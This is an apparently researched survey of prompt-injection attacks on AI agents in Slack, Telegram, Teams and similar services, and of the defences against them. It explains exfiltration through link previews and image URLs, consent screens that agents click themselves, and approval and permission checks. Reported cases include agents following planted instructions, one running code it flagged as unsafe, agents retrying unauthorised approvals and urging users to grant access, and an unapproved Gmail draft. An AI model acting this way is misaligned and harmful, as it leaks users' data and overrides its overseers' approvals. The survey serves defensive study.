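Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, warned in 2024 that link previews could leak data without anyone clicking a link. A 2025 case showed how this could defeat the precaution of limiting an agent's posts to a single private channel. The case involved an MCP server that Anthropic had published as an example for developers, which let agents read and post in Slack. An organisation that limited the agent in this way might let it post without approval, since only colleagues would see the messages.

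Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes a test in which the user asked the agent to summarise a document and post the summary for the team. The document contained instructions to put the latest message from another channel into a link. The agent posted the link in the permitted private channel, and Slack's preview software sent the message to Rehberger's server when it fetched the link. Restricting the agent to that channel limited who could read its posts, but not which websites Slack would contact to preview the links in them.

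Rehberger told Anthropic about the flaw on 27 May 2025. Anthropic archived the server two days later, possibly for unrelated reasons, and does not plan to patch it. The server still had more than 14,000 downloads a week, and Rehberger estimated from this that there could be tens of thousands of vulnerable installations. The true number could be much lower, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

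NIST's *CVE-2025-34072 Detail* (2025) lists a severity of 9.3 out of 10 from the security company VulnCheck, while Rehberger gave the flaw 7.5.

### PromptArmor's tests in February 2026

In *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, PromptArmor invited readers to test their own combinations of agent and messaging service. It set up a public website that recorded each preview request and any data sent with it. Visitors could identify the agent behind a recorded request, or report a combination that had produced no preview. PromptArmor has since closed the test and published charts of the combinations reported as risky or safe.

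The Hacker News (2026) dates the findings to February and reports that OpenClaw can leak data through Discord as well as Telegram. Apostol's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* adds combinations that involve workplace services.

| Combination | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw in Telegram, default settings | Leaked | PromptArmor |
| OpenClaw in Telegram, previews off | Did not leak | PromptArmor |
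| OpenClaw in Discord | Leaked | The Hacker News |
| Copilot Studio agents in Microsoft Teams | Leaked | Apostol |
| Certain bots in Slack | Leaked | Apostol |

The website tested only the second step of an attack, in which the service fetches a link the agent has posted. A preview request proves that this happens, but an attacker must first get the agent to post the link, which is harder with some models than others.

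The reports of safe combinations are weaker evidence than the reports of leaks. For each leak, the website had a record of the request, whereas a visitor who saw no preview might have changed a setting earlier, or the model might have declined to write the link, so another owner of the same agent could get a different result. Because the visitors were volunteers, the number of reports for each combination also partly reflects how popular that combination was.

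PromptArmor's account includes no replies from the companies. OpenClaw's *Telegram* still lists link previews as on unless the owner disables them. Slack's documentation advises developers to consider turning previews off for messages written by a language model. It is unclear whether Microsoft has changed how Teams handles links from Copilot Studio agents.

### Images in messages to oneself

In May 2026, PromptArmor reported a related leak in Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that works across a company's files, email and Teams with the user's permissions. Microsoft's documentation says the agent asks before it sends a message, but PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* found that it doesn't ask before messaging the user who is giving it instructions. This seems harmless because the user can already read everything the agent can.

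The message could contain images stored on an outside website. When the user opened the message, even without clicking anything, the request for the images went to that website with private data in the address.

The data in PromptArmor's demonstration consisted of download links that anyone could use without logging in. The attacker could therefore get whole files, even though a web address has room for only a small amount of text. The instructions took up five lines of an 81-line skill file that the user had added, and the attack worked in all five trials. Five trials of one attack don't establish a general success rate, but they show that someone could exploit the exception with Claude Opus 4.7, a current model at the time.

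### Turning previews off

No single party controls every step between the model's reply and the attacker's website, so the available remedies depend on who is trying to stop the leak.

| Remedy | Who can apply it | What it costs users |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off previews for the agent's messages | The agent's maker, the owner of an OpenClaw agent on Telegram, or the messaging service | Links appear without a title or image |
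| Allow links only to approved websites | The agent's maker or whoever runs it | The agent can't share useful pages elsewhere |
| Load only addresses that are already public | The agent's maker | Warnings about new or private pages |
| Filter the agent's replies | The agent's maker or whoever runs it | The filter sometimes removes legitimate links and text |
| Block file downloads | The administrator | People can use the files only in a browser |

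Turning off previews is the easiest defence. In Slack, a developer does this with two settings on each message, one for ordinary pages and one for images, video and audio. The first setting doesn't affect media, and Slack's documentation contradicts itself about the default for ordinary pages, so developers should set both explicitly. Rehberger recommends that any AI tool that posts to a messaging service have previews off by default. This has little downside, since users can still open the links.

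With this setting, Mara can still click a malicious link, as the developer could in the Slack AI case. The setting covers only the agent's own messages, so if she copies the link into a new message, Slack will normally fetch it.

PromptArmor wants messaging services to offer link preview settings for individual chats and channels, so that a team could turn previews off where it uses an agent and keep them elsewhere.

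An administrator who relies on an outside company's agent may have to ask that company whether it has turned previews off. Kemple's *Data & security best practices for agentic Slack apps*, a guide from Slack, recommends that administrators approve each new app and review its permissions. But it lists posting messages among the low-risk permissions that an organisation can always allow. With previews on, an agent that can read private data and post messages can also send that data outside the organisation.

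### Restricting where links lead

Before posting a reply, the agent's software can check every link in it against a list of approved websites. OpenAI notes that many legitimate sites have addresses that forward visitors elsewhere, so a link can start on an approved site and end on the attacker's. A strict list also produces many false alarms, and people who often see warnings learn to click through them.

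An approved site can also store the stolen data itself. In January 2026, Willison described an attack on the email assistant Superhuman. Superhuman allowed images from a Google address that also hosts Google Forms, so an instruction hidden in one email could make the assistant submit the contents of dozens of other emails to the attacker's form. Google was not at fault, and Superhuman fixed the problem.

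OpenAI checks the exact address instead of the site's reputation. It keeps an index of public web pages, compiled by software that has no access to users' conversations. If an address is in the index, ChatGPT may load it automatically. Otherwise, ChatGPT looks for another source or warns the user. An address that existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain anything from it, but the choice between addresses can still reveal a little. For example, an attacker who has published two pages could learn the answer to a yes-or-no question about the user by seeing which page the agent loads.

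The method fits web browsing better than office work. If Mara asks for a link to the contract, she would get a warning about her own file, because private links will not be in a public index. OpenAI also describes the check as covering pages that its agent loads, but the messaging service loads the page for a preview after the agent posts the link. To prevent leaks through previews, the agent's software would have to run the check before posting.

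### Filtering replies and protecting files

A filter can check the reply for private data as well as suspicious links. Ordinary code can recognise many passwords and API keys by their format, but it has more trouble with a client's name or a salary, which look like normal text. An injected instruction can also tell the model to disguise the data. Rehberger warns that an attacker can hide data in a link using characters that are invisible on the screen. Code can detect these characters.

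The filter has to run before any part of the reply reaches the chat. OpenClaw has an optional Telegram mode that posts an answer while the model is still writing it and edits the message as more text arrives. If a filter checked only the finished answer, Telegram might already have fetched a link from an earlier version.

Removing every link would be more reliable, but the agent could no longer point Mara to a source or send Leo a shared document. This may be acceptable for a support bot that answers from a fixed set of pages, because the software can add approved links itself.

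Administrators can also limit the damage from a leaked link. For the Copilot Cowork attack, PromptArmor recommends limiting which files each user can open and blocking downloads of sensitive files from SharePoint, Microsoft's file store, so that the agent can't create download links that work without a login. But the block also stops employees from printing those files, syncing them or opening them in the Word and Excel apps, so a company would probably use it for only a few documents.

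## Limiting what an injected agent can do

Blocking links stops data from leaving by one route, but an agent that follows an attacker's instructions may still be able to send email, change files or run commands. Some defences are therefore designed on the assumption that a few injections will work, and they limit what the agent can do afterwards. They restrict the text the model receives, the tools it has, where data may go, what the agent can access on its computer and which network addresses it can contact.

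### Less text and fewer tools

An owner can start by keeping some text away from the model. OpenClaw's filter on group history, for example, withholds messages from people who are not on the allowlist. Software can also remove text that people can't see. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming assistant that read the raw text of bug reports. Attackers could hide instructions in the formatting, where a developer viewing the report saw only blank space. Removing the hidden text would stop this attack, but not one that uses visible instructions.

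Removing tools is more reliable, because the model can't misuse a tool it doesn't have. OpenClaw publishes a restrictive starting configuration that keeps the messaging tools but turns off commands, automation and access to files. The owner then adds back what the agent needs. Software can also choose the tools for each task before the agent reads anything from outside. In a 2025 test by Microsoft researchers, this cut successful injections from 152 to 20.

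Neither method helps much when the task needs a dangerous tool. An agent that summarises a group chat and emails the result must be able to read strangers' messages and send email, which is all an attacker needs to steal the conversation.

### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control is a technique from the 1970s in which software labels data, updates the labels as the data moves, and checks them before sending the data anywhere. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), the Microsoft study with the 152 injections, adapted the technique to agents.

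First, the software gives everything the agent receives two labels. One label records whether the data is trusted. Mara's own request is trusted (T), while a group message that an attacker could have written is untrusted (U). The other label lists who may read the data, which for a group message means the members of the group.

The labels then pass to anything the model produces. The software can't tell which parts of its context a model used, so it assumes the model used all of them. A result is trusted only if every source was trusted, and a person may read it only if they may read every source. Suppose the agent combines a message from Mara's group with Dana and Tom and a contract that Mara, Dana and Leo may read:

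Trust: T combined with U gives U

Readers: {Mara, Dana, Tom} ∩ {Mara, Dana, Leo} = {Mara, Dana}

Finally, ordinary code checks the labels before each tool call. Under the trust rule, the agent may take an important action only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision. Under the reader rule, the agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

For tools that send data, a system can require that both rules be met or accept either one. *Flowsh* (2026), which applies such labels to the commands an agent runs, explains that if either is enough, data can go to someone who is not on the list of readers, but only if an attacker could not have influenced the decision. Mara can then deliberately send the group's plans to a client, but an instruction in Tom's message can't make the agent send them.

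A single message labelled untrusted makes the whole context untrusted, and the trust rule then blocks every important action. In a group chat, this could happen before the agent has done anything, because OpenClaw adds recent messages to the context along with the request.

Costa and colleagues' agent, FIDES, avoids much of this by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work. The software stores the text in a variable, and the planning model sees only the variable's name, which it can pass to a tool. If the task requires reading the text, a second model with no tools reads it and puts its answer in another variable. The planning model can open a variable if it has to, but its context then takes on the variable's labels.

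The planning model can also query the second model for a yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list. These answers can't contain an injected instruction, so the owner's rules may allow the agent to act on them, though an attacker could still make them wrong.

### Fixing the plan first

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), also separates planning from reading. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, one model reads the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, extracts facts from emails and documents. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the software applies the rules for that tool.

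The first model writes the program before the agent reads any outside text and never sees that text, so an injected instruction can't add a step. But *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) also counts an injection as successful if it corrupts a value the program uses. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) give the example of an invoice that lists an attacker's bank account. The agent pays the invoice exactly as the program specifies, and the attacker gets the money even if the invoice contains no instruction.

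CaMeL addresses this problem by recording where values came from. A rule for the payment tool could require the account number to come from Mara's own list of suppliers. However, somebody has to write such rules, and Girrens and Wang note that the protection depends on the rules being correct and complete.

Planning in advance also requires developers to describe the format of each tool's output, because the program has to handle that output before the model has seen any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) considers this a modest job, needed only once for a given set of tools.

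Tasks are harder when someone else's message determines the next step. If Mara asks the agent to do whatever Dana's email requests, no model can write the full plan without reading the email. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), FIDES can open the email and then work under tighter limits, whereas CaMeL's plan can't depend on what its tools return.

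### A group summary sent by email

Suppose Mara asks a FIDES agent to summarise her group chat with Dana and Tom and email the summary to Dana. The software stores the messages in a variable labelled untrusted and readable by the three members. The second model writes the summary, which gets the same labels. The planning model then requests an email to Dana with the summary as its text, without having read the messages or the summary.

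If Tom's messages contain an instruction to send everything to an outside address, only the second model reads it, and that model can't send email. Mara's request alone determined the tool and recipient, so the email passes the trust rule even though its text is untrusted.

The table shows what happens to this and other emails if passing either rule is enough.

| Who chose the recipient | Trust rule | Reader rule | Result |
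|---|---|---|---|
| Mara named Dana | Pass | Pass | Sent |
| Mara named Leo, who is not in the group | Pass | Fail | Sent |
| The agent opened the messages, which named Dana | Fail | Pass | Sent |
| The agent opened the messages, which named an outside address | Fail | Fail | Blocked |

The last two cases could arise if Mara asked the agent to email whoever the group had chosen to book a venue. The planning model could have the second model pick between Dana and Tom instead of opening the messages itself. Tom might still influence the choice, but he couldn't add an outside address.

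The reader rule keeps the group's messages within the group, but it doesn't prevent every harmful email. If the agent opens the messages, Tom could get it to send Dana a false message from Mara's address. The rule would allow that email because Dana has permission to read everything in the group.

Even when Mara names the recipient, Tom can tamper with the summary, for example by having the second model leave out a deadline he missed. CaMeL doesn't try to prevent this kind of harm either, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026). The summary might also include a link that carries group messages to an outside website. In Costa and colleagues' tests, the rules let an agent that had read untrusted text post in Slack only if the message contained no web addresses and respected the reader rule.

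The system also depends on accurate labels. If Mara copies Tom's message into her request, the software treats his words as hers. The labels cover only data the agent passes on directly. If the agent emails Leo only when the group has approved his budget, he learns the decision from receiving the email, whatever its contents.

### Results from 2025

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, whose 97 tasks take place in a simulated office, travel service, bank and Slack workspace. With label checks switched on, none of the benchmark's injections succeeded, either against FIDES or against an ordinary agent with the same checks. The checks also stopped many legitimate tasks. These are the shares that agents running on GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking them:

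| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding text in variables recovered some of the lost work, but FIDES still completed only about half as many Slack tasks as the unprotected agent. Some failures were intended, because several banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the trust rule exists to prevent. Others happened because GPT-4o mixed up variables. OpenAI's o1 handled variables better and raised FIDES's score on the travel tasks to 68%.

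CaMeL seemed to reduce task completion less. Narisetty and colleagues report that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that none of the injections it was designed to stop succeeded. It needed almost three times as much model input and output. CaMeL's developers also showed two ways information could leak indirectly. The two sets of results don't show which design is better, because the models and rules were different.

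### Newer attacks and lost tasks

The 2025 results came from attacks written before the defences existed. Filters and specially trained models had also done well against fixed attacks, but when researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues, who build security tools for agents, warned that the newer designs might be overrated for the same reason.

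Progent checks each tool call against a set of rules. In a test using a small open-weight model, an attack designed to make Progent loosen its rules succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because disguising the instruction may also have made the agent less likely to follow it.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with a program that rewrites an injection after seeing whether it worked. One filter blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o mini but let through 28.0% of the rewritten ones. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, although on four of the five models, agents using it completed the fewest legitimate tasks.

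The amount of lost work varies greatly between tests.

| Defence and test | Tasks completed | Successful attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2% → 27.1% | 25.8% → 4.2% | Narisetty and colleagues |
| Progent, GPT-4o mini, open-ended tasks | 46.7% → 6.7% | 59.1% → 12.7% | Ma and colleagues |
| ROPE, GPT-4o mini, open-ended tasks | 46.7% → 43.3% | 59.1% → 2.9% | Ma and colleagues |
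| Label checks added to a fixed plan, GPT-5.4 nano | 53.0% → 29.0% | 0.4% → 0% | Girrens and Wang |

The open-ended tasks come from *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark in which outside text often contains instructions the agent needs to follow. Nearly all the defences with near-perfect scores on older benchmarks did poorly on this one. Ma and colleagues found that agents using Progent lost at most seven percentage points on AgentDojo, so a company that tested it only on AgentDojo could badly underestimate the loss on open-ended tasks.

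ROPE allows a sensitive detail, such as a payment recipient, in a tool call only if it can trace the detail back to the user. It did much better than Progent on the open-ended tasks, but Ma also led the work on ROPE, so an independent test would be more convincing.

In Girrens and Wang's test, the fixed plan alone stopped all but four of 949 attacks. The label checks stopped those four, but they also rejected more than half of all plans. The test may understate the value of the checks, because the attacks worked mainly by injecting instructions, which a fixed plan already handles well. An attacker who knew about the plan could change the account number on an invoice instead. The system also gave the model only one chance to write an acceptable plan, so a more flexible version might complete more tasks.

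Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that the usual comparison exaggerates how much protection reduces an agent's usefulness. Many ordinary agents ask a person to approve important actions, while researchers typically score protected agents on what they complete alone. When nobody was available to approve actions, an ordinary agent on o3-mini completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks and FIDES completed 50.1%. A new version that gave the planning model information about the labels and rules completed 59.1%. This comparison is fair for a company that would require approval anyway, but less relevant to an OpenClaw owner whose agent runs commands without asking.

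Protection doesn't always reduce how much an agent gets done. Kolluri and colleagues also used simulated versions of Reddit and the programming site GitLab, where the agent had to comment on or upvote a post. Hiding the posts' text from the planning model stopped every attack. It also raised the completion rate in seven of eight comparisons and left the eighth unchanged, because the injected text no longer distracted the agent. The agent didn't need to read the posts to do these tasks. Mara's summary is similar, since she has already chosen the recipient. A request to "deal with" Dana's email is much harder to protect because what the agent does has to depend on what the email says.

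These tests used small or older models. Stronger ones may make fewer planning mistakes, as o1 did, but they can't complete a task that the rules forbid.

### The computer and the network

Checks on tool calls offer less protection if one of the tools can run any command. The damage an injected agent can do then depends on its sandbox. In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM carried out penetration tests (authorised break-ins) on two proprietary agent products and found out what can happen without a good sandbox.

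The first product was the programming assistant that read hidden text in bug reports. Its developers let it run only certain commands and banned some of their options. But several permitted commands had lesser-known features that could run other programs, so anyone who could file a report could take control of the assistant's container once a developer using it asked it to look at the report. From there, the researchers reached cloud storage that held copies of other customers' code.

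The second product let users build and publish their own chatbots. The model identified a piece of code as potentially unsafe but ran it anyway. Users could also run code through a testing screen that didn't involve the model, so better model training wouldn't have prevented this. The container held security certificates and details of internal services, and files from one session could remain accessible to the next user.

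The container in the second product could contact any outside address, and the researchers connected the first product's container to their own server. They recommend allowing connections only to approved destinations, as Claude Tag's proxy does. Mara's summary agent might need to reach only the messaging service, her email provider and the company that runs the model. This restriction would stop a hijacked program from contacting an attacker's server directly, but the attacker could still misuse an approved service, for example through a link preview.

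The first product's developers had also relied on their company's existing monitoring. It didn't flag the agent's activity, because the activity came from a trusted internal service. Eykholt and colleagues recommend recording what the agent read and decided as well as the commands it ran.

The study covered only two products, so it can't show how common these faults are, and neither product worked in a group chat. The researchers had access to the first product's code, although they say a determined attacker could have managed without it. The study does show that professional developers and security reviews failed to prevent some familiar mistakes.

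OpenClaw has had similar trouble. Of the 470 advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues collected, 77 concerned the component that controls which commands may run. It checked the text of each command, so attackers could get past it by writing a forbidden command in a form the check didn't cover. Another 39 concerned the sandbox. The sandbox's strength depended on the settings of the underlying container software, so an owner who turned it on could still have weak protection.

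### What OpenClaw counts as a vulnerability

If a message causes an OpenClaw agent to delete its owner's files, the project considers this a vulnerability only if the attack also crosses a security boundary, such as a permission check or a sandbox.

This policy makes practical sense because developers can fix a faulty permission check and test the repair, but they can't write a patch that makes a model ignore every malicious sentence. If each new wording of an attack counted as a separate vulnerability, the reports would never end, and they could crowd out reports of faults that the project can fix.

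But approval prompts and the sandbox are off by default, so an injected instruction can do serious damage without crossing any boundary. An owner can lose files this way whether or not the project calls it a vulnerability. Eykholt and colleagues point out that the instruction could, in theory, also make the agent change OpenClaw's own code or settings and turn off its security features. They attribute this to letting the agent act with all the owner's powers, so they and the project largely agree about the cause.

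Suwansathit and colleagues criticise OpenClaw for splitting its checks into separate decisions, which they want replaced with a unified policy. They found three flaws, each rated moderate or high, that together let an attacker get from a model's tool call to running code on the owner's computer.

*ASTELD* (2026), which presents a system for classifying agents and uses OpenClaw as a case study, traces the flaws to a different cause. It argues that OpenClaw's protections assume a trusted local computer, but people run OpenClaw on networks where that assumption is false. A unified policy built on the same assumption would have the same weakness, so the project would need to change both the policy and the assumption.

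More settings won't necessarily help owners. OpenClaw has permission lists for the whole installation and for each agent, session and tool, with complicated rules about which list takes priority. Eykholt and colleagues warn that an owner can easily write a valid policy that allows more than they intended, and an automated audit can't detect this because it has no information about what the owner wanted.

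The restrictive configuration is a safer starting point. It also means that if an injected instruction makes the agent run a command the owner has blocked, the attack has crossed a boundary, and OpenClaw no longer has a reason under its own policy to dismiss a report of it.

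## Approvals and limits on delegated actions

Turning off a tool stops every use of it, including the ones the owner wants. Mara may be happy for an agent to pay her firm's regular suppliers but no one else. She can limit in advance which payments the agent may make, or require it to get her approval before making risky ones.

### What an approval has to settle

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions for a useful approval. An attacker who controls the agent must be unable to produce the approval, and it must cover exactly the action that then runs. European payment rules already require something similar. The code a customer uses to approve an online payment must depend on the amount and the payee, and changing either invalidates the code.

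Suppose Mara asks an agent in the firm's Slack channel to pay a printer's invoice for €2,400.

| Detail | In Mara's payment | The danger if the approval leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | Mara, identified by her permanent Slack ID | Anyone in the channel can approve |
| Action | One payment of €2,400 to the printer's account number | The agent pays a different sum or a different payee |
| Account used | The firm's current account | The money comes out of the tax reserve |
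| Expiry | One use within ten minutes | The agent uses the approval again next week |

Mara also needs an accurate description of what she is approving. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as approvers of an email request. The user wanted to send a report to their boss, but the agent secretly added a second recipient. All 15 models approved the request when the agent described the email in its own words and left out the second recipient, but they all refused when ordinary software listed the recipients from the actual tool call.

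With the accurate description, the models caught 98% of a wider set of attacks, up from 30%. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material. Some products use models as approvers, but the researchers tested no people, so the figures don't show how often Mara would notice the extra recipient.

### When a colleague presses the button

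The simplest way for an agent to get approval is to ask in the thread. Suppose it asks whether to pay the printer, and Tom, who needs the brochures by Friday, replies "yes" before Mara sees the question. His reply goes into the context, and the model has to decide whether it counts as approval. In *Agents of Chaos*, the non-owner whose request led Ash to wipe its email setup also gave the confirmation. Even if Mara replies "yes", she may be answering someone else's question.

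In Workato's software for building workplace agents, only the person the agent asks can approve an action. According to Workato's *Chat interface*, the agent posts a button in the Slack thread, and clicking it opens a window with the details. The software checks who clicked. If the agent had asked Mara, she could correct a detail and confirm, while Tom would get an error message. The whole channel can see that something is waiting for approval.

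Checking who clicked doesn't guarantee that the agent then makes the payment Mara saw. Kodathala and colleagues built a reference design, ASU, that checks this too. The agent sends its tool call to a gateway, a separate server it can't control. The gateway writes out the call in a standard form, d, and computes a short code from it:

h = SHA-256(d)

Changing the amount by a cent changes the code h. The gateway shows the payment on Mara's phone, which signs a message containing h with a passkey, a secret key the agent can't reach. The gateway then runs the stored call once. If the agent resubmits the call with another account number, its code won't match the signed one and the gateway won't run it.

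Approving on a phone would also help if a thief took over Mara's Slack account, since the thief could press a button in Slack but wouldn't have her passkey. But in the researchers' experiments, the phone added no measurable protection over a trusted window on the agent's own computer. The phone helps only if an attacker controls that computer or the account where the approval appears.

### Approvals in existing agent software

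Kodathala and colleagues also audited ten programs that developers use to build or run agents. For eight approval mechanisms, they could test whether the action that ran was the one a person had approved. Three passed and one passed in part. In the other four, anything else with access to the paused task, such as another program or a later step in the software, could change the action after the person approved it.

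In five mechanisms, restoring the task to an earlier state let the action run twice on a single approval. Seven mechanisms were tested with floods of requests, and none limited them. In five programs, a single model response created 20 pending approvals. The audit suggests that adding an approval step from a standard toolkit is often not enough, though a careful developer can add the missing checks.

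The researchers reviewed OpenClaw's code without running it. They praised its approval window for commands, which reveals invisible characters and hides secrets. An owner who chooses "allow always" permits only that command, with the same details and in the same folder.

### What the settings promise

Users of commercial agents often choose in a settings menu when the agent must ask for permission. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested whether five products followed these choices: the Claude chatbot, Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork, OpenAI's Codex, ChatGPT in chat mode, and ChatGPT in agent mode, which operates a remote browser. They also classified 21 research proposals and existing open-source systems by how users set permissions.

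| How the user sets permissions | Proposals | Commercial agents |
|---|---|---|
| No setting, so the system infers them | 5 | ChatGPT agent mode |
| Instructions in ordinary language | 6 | None |
| Labels such as "private" and "public" | 3 | None |
| Fixed choices such as "always", "once" and "never" | 5 | The other four |
| Rules with a set structure | 2 | None |
| The user's own program code | 1 | None |

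The proposals add up to 22 because one offers two methods.

The clearest mismatch was in the Claude chatbot, which created a Gmail draft without asking even though drafts were set to "Needs approval". The browser's log showed that the software had marked the action as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. A draft does little harm until someone sends it, but a user who wanted to be asked every time had no setting that guaranteed it, because the alternatives were "Always allow" and "Blocked".

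In Claude Cowork, users couldn't withdraw permission to read or delete files in a folder. According to the permission screen, the permission would end with the task. A new task started without it, but reopening the old task restored it. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval before every action covered by a permission. Its agent mode had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking for approval.

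Codex offered automatic review by a model as an explicit option, off by default. Once turned on, it applied to every tool in the session. Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial products tend to make users choose between constant approval prompts and an automatic reviewer they can barely control.

These products may have changed since the summer, and the researchers didn't test any of them inside a messaging service. An administrator can run a similar test in Slack by setting a harmless action to require approval, asking the agent to do it, and checking the connected service's log to see whether the action ran before anyone approved it.

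### An agent that presses Approve

An approval screen also fails if the agent can press the button itself. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) tested this with agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. The agents operated a browser in which the user was supposedly logged in, and all the websites were Hossen's own.

In the first scenario, the user asked for a summary of a page about exporting billing data. A two-sentence note on the page claimed an access review was holding up the work and told the reader to choose the "default positive option". The agent followed a link to a consent screen and gave an outside program access to the user's account. In the second scenario, the user asked the agent to finish any pending setup tasks, and the page supplied an outside web address to receive the account's billing notices.

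| Defence | Unauthorised actions completed | Authorised actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73 of 73 | 19 of 19 |
| Written instruction to the model | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Check by the service | 0 of 70 | 73 of 73 |

The written instruction told the model that only the user's request could authorise access. Hossen tested it only on Haiku, in the first scenario. On an earlier version of the pages, with plain labels such as "OAuth consent", one attack in ten succeeded. A developer who tested the instruction only on those pages would have thought it much more effective than it was.

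Before the agent read any pages, Hossen gave the service a list of what the user's request allowed, and the service's own check refused everything else. The agents still tried to complete the unauthorised action in all 70 runs, sometimes repeatedly. Like the address check missing in the Instagram case, this check is ordinary code that runs at the point where the action takes effect.

The list has to be specific. When the user authorised access to one account and the page requested access to another with a similar name, Haiku tried to approve the wrong account in all five runs. GPT-5.5 detected the difference in all eight of its runs. The perfect score shows only that the check works when the list is correct, because the software that produced the list recognised just two forms of request, both written by Hossen. Producing a correct list from whatever Mara types is a harder problem.

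The findings apply most directly to chat agents that can use a browser where their owner is logged in, since a message in the channel could serve the same purpose as the note. An agent without such a browser can't press a consent button in the owner's name. Hossen's sites also lacked the login or second confirmation that some real services require at the approval step.

The agents' final reports may be a greater danger in chat. In the first scenario, after the service blocked the approval, the agents told the user to approve the access review in 49 of 53 reports. In a Slack thread, that would look like advice from the team's own agent, and a colleague might follow it. The person approving should therefore get the details from the service rather than the agent's summary.

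### Permission for one task

OAuth permissions usually cover a type of action. A bank can ask the user whether an agent may make transfers, but that permission doesn't limit the agent to sending $100 to Bob, as Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond OAuth*. Their system, PAuth, treats the user's request as permission for only the actions needed to carry it out, and no permission remains afterwards.

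In their example, the user asks the agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. The user signs the request so that the agent can't alter it. Chase's own model translates the request into a short program, and ordinary software works out from this which transfer Chase should expect:

If balance > 1,000, payment = balance ÷ 4

Citi reports a balance of $1,200 and signs the figure. Chase checks the signature, calculates $300 and accepts a transfer of that amount to Citi. If an injected instruction makes the agent request $301 or name another recipient, Chase asks the user before accepting the transfer.

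Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 calls that departed from them. It flagged all 634 calls. It allowed only 71 of the tasks without a prompt in their original wording, but all 100 after the researchers rewrote the vague ones. Chat requests are often vague. "Send Leo the latest contract" doesn't specify the file or address, so Mara would probably get a prompt. The agent could fill in the details and have her sign the longer version, but then she would have to check it.

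Each bank or file store would also have to adopt the system or work through a trusted intermediary, and each would see the text of the user's request. Until then, a company can limit how long an agent's permission lasts. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) recommends also limiting the number of uses, because a fast agent can do a lot of damage in ten minutes. Anthropic's planned one-time grants for Claude Tag follow the same principle.

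### Approval fatigue and unattended work

Approval requests work only if people read them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions. One group decided whether to approve each action, another saw only the actions that a model forwarded to them, and the third set its own rules first.

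| Group | Prompts per person | Total time | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about every action | 18 | 142 seconds | 59.6% |
| Model decided what to ask | 10 | 120 seconds | 53.9% |
| Own rules | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including setup | 39.6% |

The first group spent about eight seconds on each decision and still allowed two in five of the unrequested actions. The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the second group for approval, so the people, not the model, allowed 46% of them. Cutting the number of prompts by almost half didn't make people more careful.

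People in the third group could have settled many decisions in advance, but 81% of their rules told the agent to ask. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan assigned some people to this group after the random allocation had ended, which weakens the comparison. Approval wasn't always a mistake. The most popular unrequested action was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which some users may have welcomed.

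The session lasted about 11 minutes with no real money at stake, so it can't show whether people become careless after weeks of prompts. Other evidence suggests they do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems involving agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. These numbers don't measure the risk of automatic approval, because the reports leave out people who use it without trouble.

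The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) say that repeated approvals can reflect tiredness or a deadline, so software that learns from them may treat them as a sign of trust in the agent when the user just wants to finish work. Attackers can exploit the same tiredness by flooding an approver with requests. When Kodathala and colleagues tested this on a simulated human approver, the attack succeeded 45% to 60% of the time even with ASU, though that range depends on their assumptions about how people behave.

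Requiring approval can also delay work. If the agent needs Mara's approval at three in the morning, the printer doesn't get paid until she wakes up. The FIDES tests showed that an agent can get more done unattended if its rules settle more of the decisions.

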